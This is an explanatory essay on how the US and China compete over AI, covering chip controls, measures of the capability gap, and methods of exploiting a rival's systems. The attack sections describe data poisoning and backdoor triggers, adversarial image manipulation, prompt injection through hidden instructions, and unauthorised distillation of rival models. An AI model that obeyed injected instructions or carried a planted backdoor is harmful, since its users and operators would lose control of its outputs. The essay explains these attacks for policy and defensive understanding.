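# How Great Powers Try to Outpace, Copy and Subvert Each Other's AI

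## What does it mean to exploit a rival's AI?

States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) can try to build better systems than a rival, copy or steal what the rival has built, or make the rival's systems fail. Only copying, theft and sabotage strictly count as exploiting the rival's AI. Building is still relevant because governments choose between these approaches or combine them, and because a copied model loses value faster when its original developer moves on to the next one sooner.

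Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning chatbots, coding assistants and other software that can do many kinds of task. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models. Armed forces also use narrower systems, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Developers build both kinds with machine learning, and most ways of copying or attacking them follow from how it works.

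### How developers make a model and how users reach it

In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that extracts rules from examples, rather than writing the rules directly as in ordinary software. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its "weight". During training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. They can be stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

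Training an AI model requires data, algorithms (the network's design and the method for training it) and compute (the processing power supplied by specialised chips). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages of development. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the public internet. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model that has learned a broad range of patterns. Post-training adapts that model to its intended uses through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less compute but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

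A developer can release a finished model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The developer cannot recall the weights afterwards, and users can strip out the safeguards. Either way, answering requests also takes compute, so data centres matter as much for using AI as for making it. Recent "reasoning" models take more compute because they generate intermediate steps before they answer.

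Whether a developer offers a model through an interface or as a download also determines what an attacker can do with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attackers by what they know and what they control. An outsider with an API account has "query access", which means they can send inputs and see the outputs. Someone with the weights and the details of training can mount a "white-box" attack, working out in advance which inputs will make the model fail.

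### Six places where a rival can act

Each link in this chain gives a competitor something to outdo, take or break.

| Action | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | What the victim may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a better chain | Chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and money | A more capable model of its own | Published models and test scores; large purchases of chips |
| Copy outputs | Accounts on the rival's interface, or a downloaded open-weight model, plus a model of its own to train | Training material that shortens parts of development | Unusual volumes or patterns of requests; nothing if the weights are public |
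| Steal weights or methods | A way into the developer's network, or an insider | With weights, the whole model; with methods, know-how for its own training | A very large outgoing transfer in the case of weights; perhaps nothing in the case of a method |
| Corrupt the training data | Influence over some of the material the rival will train on | Faulty or hidden behaviour in the rival's model | Odd errors, or nothing until a trigger appears |
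| Deceive the finished system | Control over something the system takes in, such as an object, image or text | A wrong output at a useful moment | A mistake that may look like ordinary error |
| Damage the data centre | Physical or network access to the building, its power supply or its chips | Delay to the rival, with no new capability for the attacker | The outage, though not always its author |

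Copying outputs relies on distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms set by the teacher model's owner. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but cannot copy the whole of another.

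A thief who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without the team, the months of research or the cost of training. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to steal. Methods are far easier to move, because an algorithmic secret may fit into a sentence on an internal messaging platform, and many leave a company when a researcher who knows them changes jobs. Chip designs are also sensitive, but a thief can do little with them without an advanced factory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs most of those.

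An attacker can corrupt a model before it exists through data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker may want to make the model generally unreliable or to give it a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Poisoning does not require a break-in, because developers gather so much data from public sources. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a large dataset is often a list of links to files on other people's servers, so no single organisation controls what it contains.

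Attackers can deceive an AI system after it has been trained. In an evasion attack, they alter an input or an object so that the model misreads it. Prompt injection targets language models. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will process, and the model may follow them. Military measures to deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI are called counter-AI.

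In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army's Cyber Institute imagined an American system that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles from photographs. The enemy could poison the training data in peacetime by painting red stars on any vehicle it expects the Americans to photograph. The system would learn to treat the star as part of what a tank looks like, and might then miss the tanks when the enemy goes to war without the stars. Repainting the tanks once the system is in service would be evasion. The enemy could also send out different vehicles, watch which ones provoke a response, and gradually reconstruct what the system counts as a threat. An enemy able to query the system could use the answers to gather intelligence about its owner as well as to copy the model. For example, it could test whether photographs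 of a particular secret weapon were in the training data, and so learn that the weapon was no longer secret.

Official catalogues differ on what counts as an attack on AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses seven classes of attack, one of which covers the hardware that models run on, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. NIST's catalogue leaves conventional intrusions into the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity. By that division, breaking into a server to copy a model's weights is a conventional crime, even though weights are a new kind of property. Poisoning and evasion are new kinds of attack because they work on the learning itself.

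### Why these flaws differ from software bugs

A conventional software bug is usually a mistake at an identifiable place in the code. Someone finds it, the vendor writes a patch, and every customer installs that patch. Andrew Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a CSET primer, was an early account for policymakers of why this routine breaks down for machine learning. It explained that developers often cannot patch machine-learning flaws the way they patch software, and that attackers can exploit some of them with little or no access to the victim's network. Later work has kept returning to both points.

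In a demonstration by Lohn, a common image-recognition model labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown, as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. Lohn then made slight changes across the picture, too faint for a person to notice easily, and the model labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and about a second to run. Instead of adjusting the model's weights until it gave the right label, as training does, Lohn kept the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels until it gave the wrong one, limiting how far any one pixel could change. This required an exact copy of the model. Without one, an attacker still has a fair chance of causing some error, but much less control over which error.

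That classifier had learned statistical regularities that held across its training pictures, and Lohn found a picture where they didn't hold. The failure didn't come from a programming mistake. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy study from Harvard, attributes the attacker's advantage to the fact that no finite training set can cover the unlimited artificial variations someone can invent. Adding examples of known tricks to the training set therefore gives only limited protection.

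Known flaws in AI models can be hard to fix. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes the winning entry in a competition to harden image classifiers against manipulated images. The winners trained their model on more than a billion additional images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. The same type of manipulation still fooled it more than half the time. Cost can rule out a repair even when developers know what to do. When OpenAI noticed a flaw affecting GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, it judged the problem too minor to justify retraining at an estimated $4.6 million. Defending a model against one attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. For example, a model that has become harder to trick into missing a real tank may become easier to trick into reporting a tank that is not there.

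Cryptographers can prove that some schemes are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so engineers adopt defences because they seem to work. Reliably detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as building a classifier that resists them, so defenders cannot simply screen them out.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker puts commands into the text a language model reads, is a recent example. Database engineers learned long ago to stop a similar attack, SQL injection, in which a hostile user types commands into a form meant for data. They did it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever fully stop prompt injection, according to Infosecurity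 Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* tells organisations to treat it as a residual risk and design their systems around it.

A demonstration published by the Chinese company Tencent in 2019 illustrates Lohn's point about access. A small sticker on the road made a Tesla on automatic steering swerve. Because the sticker touched no computer, the victim's security team would have no intrusion to detect. The same is true when someone poisons a public web page that a developer later collects.

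Not all of these attacks are reliable. Lohn and Hoffman found that published exploits against machine learning tend to fail easily outside the laboratory, often because their inventors assume that attackers will have the access they need. The conventional software around a model also has ordinary bugs, which patches can fix.

### Governments, armed forces and companies

Saying "China copied" or "America leads" hides who did what, because companies build the frontier models. In earlier decades, the US government and firms close to it developed technologies of this strategic importance. Toner observes that advanced AI is now being developed entirely within private industry, with little visibility for Congress or the executive branch. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for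 AI between 2013 and 2024. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

Governments fund research, restrict chip exports and run intelligence services. Armed forces buy or adapt models, use them and have to worry about an enemy's counter-AI. Both share some, but not all, of their interests with AI companies. An American firm's lead becomes a military advantage only once the armed forces adopt its products, and an army that buys a commercial model also inherits the effects of anything planted in its training data.

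The distinction between a state and its companies matters most when someone assigns blame. If a Chinese company breaks an American company's terms of service to train a competing product, that is a dispute between firms unless a government directed or assisted it. Toner treats it as an open question whether Chinese firms coordinate their distillation and whether Beijing helps them, and asked US law enforcement and intelligence agencies to find out. The boundary between state and company is harder to draw in China, where government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000, according to Stanford's survey, as cited by Quartz. But government funding of a company is not evidence that officials ordered a particular act.

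### Why the United States and China, and where Russia comes in

The United States and China dominate the subject because they develop so much of the world's frontier AI. The Next Web (2026), citing the Stanford survey, reported that American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, double China's 2024 count. The United States also had 5,427 data centres and 23 times China's private investment, though that ratio leaves out China's government guidance funds. The two countries were much closer in performance than in spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent. Each country therefore has AI systems that the other might want to copy or see fail.

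Russia acts mainly through its intelligence services and army. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, has warned that state hackers are targeting British AI research and the sensitive data behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the warning, *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*, lists Russia alongside China, North Korea and Iran. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell name Russia and China as states that are developing, and in some cases already deploying, AI for irregular warfare. A country can do much of this without its own frontier model, since planting text on the web or disguising a vehicle takes little compute. Russia may also get help from other states. DIGIT's *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?* describes a study by researchers at the Turing Institute's security centre of how far Russia, China, Iran and North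 Korea cooperate on AI.

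## Do a faster programme and more data give a state a lasting lead?

A state can outbuild a rival without access to the rival's systems. It can help its companies get more chips and electricity, better data and more skilled researchers, and it can try to keep the rival from getting them. The United States does both. Whether this produces a lasting lead depends on how much each input improves the models and whether a follower can match them with fewer resources.

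### What a faster programme needs

Developers need chips to train a model, serve customers and run experiments to work out how to train the next one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival can therefore test more ideas as well as train a bigger model. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

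Scarcity may make the poorer side more inventive. DeepSeek, for example, has produced well-known methods for getting more out of fewer chips. Epoch AI doubts that this closes the gap, because richer companies can run more experiments, probably employ the best researchers, and can adopt any method a Chinese company publishes. Companies with plenty of compute also produced most of the big advances, including reasoning models.

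China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some Americans expect this to decide the AI contest. Zilan Qian disputes this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, arguing that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that electricity can't provide compute without advanced chips and memory. Cheap power does make it easier to use inefficient chips.

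The position on talent is more mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers and publishes on AI risk. But those who leave rarely go back. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. People of Chinese origin make up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States, so the American advantage in talent depends partly on whether they want to stay and are allowed to.

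### How large is the American lead?

The most widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number and gives more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, at 157.3. The margins of error just overlap. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. Release dates show the same gap, since the first American model to pass Kimi K3's score came out on 5 March 2026 and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July.

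Kimi K3 was an unusually strong release, though. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four months to 14. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours put it at about six and a half months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated eight months for DeepSeek V4, which came out in April. By the end of November, after American companies had released another round of models, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

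The gap in compute is much wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The ratio between the two countries as a whole is smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

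Single sites show the same imbalance. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, yet Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the American chip usually used for comparison, at a cost of $6.4 billion. It projects the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

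The Institute for Progress calculated from past trends that sixteen times the compute should give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover about half of this through distillation, which leaves a lead of about six and a half months. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies about as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips. ChinaTalk notes that evidence on distillation is scarce, and suspects that followers gain more than this in total, since they can also wait a few months and buy specialised training data at a fraction of the original price.

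### Why the measures disagree

In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* declared the American lead in AI all but erased. In September, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, President Trump said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Two weeks later, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

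The percentage is the least informative of these. Kimi K3's score on the Epoch index is also about 3 percent below Claude Fable 5's, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to one older model and 150 to another. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 would be 8 percent. The chess-style ratings on popular chatbot leaderboards have the same defect. Months are a better unit because they don't depend on where the scale starts.

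The answer also depends on the skill being tested. Axios relied on a ranking for front-end coding, or building the visible part of websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which British and American government testers published a week after the model's release, shows it doing far worse. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, and Kimi K3 did so with none. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so a government worried about cyberattacks should not take too much comfort from these results.

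Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates the American lead, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In a mild example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose but ranked below it on independent indexes, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

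The size of a lead also depends on the date one counts from. Public comparisons start when a model goes on sale, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which brings it to about nine. A lag can be measured as how long ago the leader had the follower's present score, or as how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. The two figures match only if both sides keep improving at the same steady pace.

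Trump did not say what he was measuring. A one-year gap is within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023 and close to the gap one would predict from compute alone, but it is well above most estimates of the gap between actual models in 2026. A gap of a year and a half is outside Epoch's range.

### Do larger datasets decide the contest?

People often argue that China will win because it has more data. The country has a huge population, extensive surveillance and a government that treats data as a national asset. Knowing how much a model gains from extra data helps to test this argument.

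Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because language is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated. The term with N shrinks as the model grows and the term with D shrinks as the data grows, so more data does not reduce the error that comes from a model being too small.

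Doubling D multiplies the data term by 2^−β. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.28, so the term falls by about 18 percent. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its data term was about 0.16 out of a total error of 1.94. Doubling the data would have lowered the total to 1.91, an improvement of 1.5 percent. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's charts and concluded that the fit had been poor. They put β at about 0.37. With that value, each doubling cuts the data term by 22 percent, but the term is much smaller at Chinchilla's size in their version, so the total improves by only 0.9 percent.

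These percentages show diminishing returns, but they don't measure the gain in usefulness, because a small fall in prediction error can go with a useful gain in skill. Halving the data term takes about 12 times the data by the original estimate and nearly seven times by the later one. Training on twice the data also takes about twice the compute if the model stays the same size, so a country that is short of chips cannot get much out of a data surplus.

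China may not have a surplus of the right kind of data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, Qian writes, and platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers. Chinese companies also have little reason to share data with each other. Developers in both countries therefore start with much the same web data, most of it Western.

Data collected for one task also can't easily serve another. The formula assumes that the training text resembles the test text. A billion hours of street-camera footage may improve face recognition, but it does very little to help a model interpret sonar echoes or fix software. Lohn exploited this weakness with the castle and the triceratops. It therefore makes little sense to add up a nation's data as if it were all interchangeable.

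The formula also describes pre-training, which now takes a much smaller part of the effort. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 percent to 55 percent. Post-training needs specialised material, such as expert solutions and practice environments where a model attempts a task and is scored. China's industry for producing it is at a very early stage by comparison.

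Much of the training data is now synthetic, meaning that models generate it. A model can write thousands of attempts at a programming problem, a computer can run them, and the developer can train on the ones that work. This further weakens the case for a data advantage, because a country with enough chips can generate data it hasn't collected. The method works best where a machine can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

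War is much harder to simulate. A simulator can produce endless pictures of tanks, but its designers have to guess how a real enemy will hide, jam signals and change tactics. Records of actual fighting are scarce and go out of date as weapons change. China has especially few, because its last large war was against Vietnam in 1979. Russia and Ukraine have been collecting such data since 2022, and Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system alone had gathered two million hours of drone video. The United States has fought far more recently than China, though not against an opponent with comparable forces. China is short of some of the data it would most want for military AI, even though people usually credit it with a data advantage. It can fill part of the gap with exercises and lessons from other countries' wars.

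### Have American chip controls worked?

Chips affect the pace of AI development more than data does, so the United States has tried hardest to withhold chips from China. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside a processor and supplies it with data.

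These limits constrain Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so the company's total output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 23 million for Nvidia, or less than 4 percent. Memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, that figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Huawei's manufacturing partner also cannot buy the machines needed to make denser circuits, so Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

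China has evaded the controls, however, sometimes on a very large scale. TSMC made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). RAND estimates that they are equivalent to roughly a million H100s, which is more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total.

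Chinese companies also found legal ways to get computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. Above all, they rented chips. The old rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to a Chinese company but let that company use them in someone else's data centre. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, intending to train a model on rented servers there and fly home with it.

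A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Early signs suggest the rule is having an effect. Within days, Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that Zhipu AI had allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region had idle capacity. It is too early to say how large the effect will be. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so either change could explain a slowdown in Chinese releases.

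Enforcement has worked before. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours.

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that they push Chinese developers to build on Chinese hardware, so that America loses both the market and its influence. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but DeepSeek is in fact moving its software to Huawei's chips. Huawei can't yet make enough of them, though, which weakens the argument. In January 2026 the American government partly accepted Huang's view and approved sales to China of the H200, a more capable successor to the H100, but the Chinese government told its companies to hold off to protect its own chip industry. The Council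 on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The lag between the two countries' models has not grown steadily under the controls. This does not show that the controls failed, because no one can observe how close Chinese models would be with unrestricted access to chips. There is strong evidence that China makes far fewer chips, and worse ones, than it would like. There is less evidence that this holds back its models, because smuggling, renting and distillation have made up for much of the shortage.

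### How much is a lead of six months worth?

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when the technology is improving faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the follower improves at the same rate but is 6.5 months behind, the leader can handle tasks 2^(6.5/3.6), or about 3.5, times as long. When the best American model can handle 27-hour tasks, the best Chinese one would handle tasks of a little under eight hours.

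The factor is very sensitive to the lag, so the disagreement over measurement has large consequences:

| Lag in months | Basis for the figure | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Kimi K3 at release, from Epoch AI's scores | 2.3 times |
| 6.5 | Late-2026 estimate reported by 80,000 Hours | 3.5 times |
| 9 | Upper estimate in Tom's Hardware | 5.7 times |
| 13 | Compute alone, as reported by ChinaTalk | 12 times |
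| 18 | Trump's "maybe a year and a half" | 32 times |

This calculation assumes that both sides improve at the same constant rate, so that the lag stays fixed. It also takes the lag from one measure and the doubling time from another. As a rough check, a gain of five points on the Epoch index corresponded to about one doubling of METR's measure when Epoch AI launched the index, so Kimi K3's deficit of five points is about a factor of two, close to the first row. METR's tasks are also mostly software, and being able to do programming tasks 3.5 times as long doesn't make an army 3.5 times as strong.

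### Could a temporary lead become permanent?

Some people think that even a short lead could settle the contest for good. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The argument is that once AI systems do AI research, the leader will have the best systems and the most chips to run them on, so its progress will speed up more than its rival's. Epoch AI considers this a real possibility within a few years and notes that it could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a lag of 6.5 months would put the leader ahead by a factor of 12 instead of 3.5. If the leader could turn an advantage of that size into cyberattacks that the rival could not stop, or into new weapons, it might prevent the rival from ever catching up.

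A state can keep a lasting lead only if it advances faster than its knowledge spreads. So far knowledge has spread quickly. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, several other developers produced their own within months, some of them with much less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just by learning that something is possible, a rival knows where to put its effort. Theft and distillation spread knowledge even faster.

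But these cases all involve products that outsiders could examine or read about. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give its rivals much less to learn from. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understands a new method immediately still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The argument for a decisive advantage is therefore strongest if the leading companies stop releasing their best work.

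A second objection is that putting an invention to use takes time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that how fast AI spreads through an economy depends on how fast people and organisations can change, which takes decades for important technologies. Armed forces have to buy a system, test it, train people to use it and rewrite their plans around it. A six-month lead could easily disappear during a single procurement cycle. I would not extend this argument to every use of AI, because a model that finds flaws in a rival's networks needs no new factory or retrained army. If a short lead ever proves decisive, cyber operations are a likely place for it.

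In the 2024 essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked advocates of racing what the leader would do after reaching AGI a year before anyone else. AGI here means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. The leader could try to cripple the rival's programme by hacking it, or bomb its data centres. It could share the technology to placate the rival. Or it could enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the rival catches up. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the violent options, and the peaceful ones don't preserve the lead. Asking the AGI for a better plan wouldn't help either if the only plans that work are ones the government has already refused to carry out.

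Gwern cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. The United States had a monopoly for about four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. In the remarks CBS News reported, the longest AI lead Trump mentioned was two years. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but the United States never did. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI system might help design better successors, which a bomb can't do. But it does show that a government can hold an overwhelming advantage for years and still decline to use it to make that advantage permanent.

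A lead also has more modest uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the democracies to have as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down and make their systems safe without falling behind. This answers Gwern's question without requiring domination, but it depends on knowing how large a lead is enough. When Qian asked people in Washington who favoured this approach, none had a clear answer.

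## How do developers copy a rival's model by questioning it?

A developer that is short of chips can make up part of the shortage through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can get these answers without a break-in, because the stronger model's owner sells them to customers. The dispute is over who may buy the answers and how buyers may use them.

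### From matched probabilities to copied text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the original method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They designed it for models that recognise images and speech, as Toner points out. Such a model computes a score z for every label it knows and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

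Here p_i is the probability of label i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a tank and scores "tank" at 10, "truck" at 6 and "cow" at 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2 percent, 1.8 percent and 0.01 percent. At a temperature of 4, they soften to 68, 25 and 7 percent. A plain label would teach the student model only that the picture shows a tank, but the softened probabilities also teach it that this tank looks much more like a truck than like a cow, which helps it classify pictures it has not seen.

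Training then adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

The q_i are the student's own probabilities at the same temperature. The sum is smallest when they equal the teacher's for every label.

A chatbot's "labels" are the tens of thousands of tokens that could come next in a text. Companies that sell access to a model usually return the text it writes and keep most of these probabilities to themselves, so a copier trains the student on the text. The student processes the question and the teacher's answer up to some point, and training makes the teacher's next token more probable:

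Loss = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the question and y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. The formula is the earlier one with the teacher's probability set to 1 for the token it produced and 0 for all others. Each token therefore carries less information than a full set of probabilities would, so the copier collects more answers to compensate. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can still use the 2015 method, because the weights give access to every probability.

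The developer first chooses tasks at which the teacher is better than its own model, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and filters them, for example by running the code or having another model score each response. It then trains the student on the answers that remain. The student must already be fairly capable, so distillation does not replace pre-training.

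The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba researchers described a more systematic version in April 2025. They used two OpenAI models to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of compute because they can use one expensive query again and again.

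A teacher model can also set the problems and grade the student's attempts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme for this purpose. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording.

### Why worked reasoning is worth more than answers

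Suppose a training example contains the problem 17 × 24 and only its answer, 408. The student can reduce its error by memorising the number, which will not help it with 18 × 23. If the example also includes the steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408), the student is trained to predict every token in them, and the procedure works for other numbers. The difference is larger for harder tasks. The answer to a hard programming problem may be a one-line change, while the reasoning behind it can run to thousands of tokens, including the ideas that failed.

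Training a model to reason from scratch is also expensive, because developers usually have to reward it for correct results over a very large number of attempts before it works through problems reliably. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed more than 60 Chinese papers with military links and told Reuters that their authors were trying to transfer this costly reasoning into smaller models they could control, MyJoyOnline reported.

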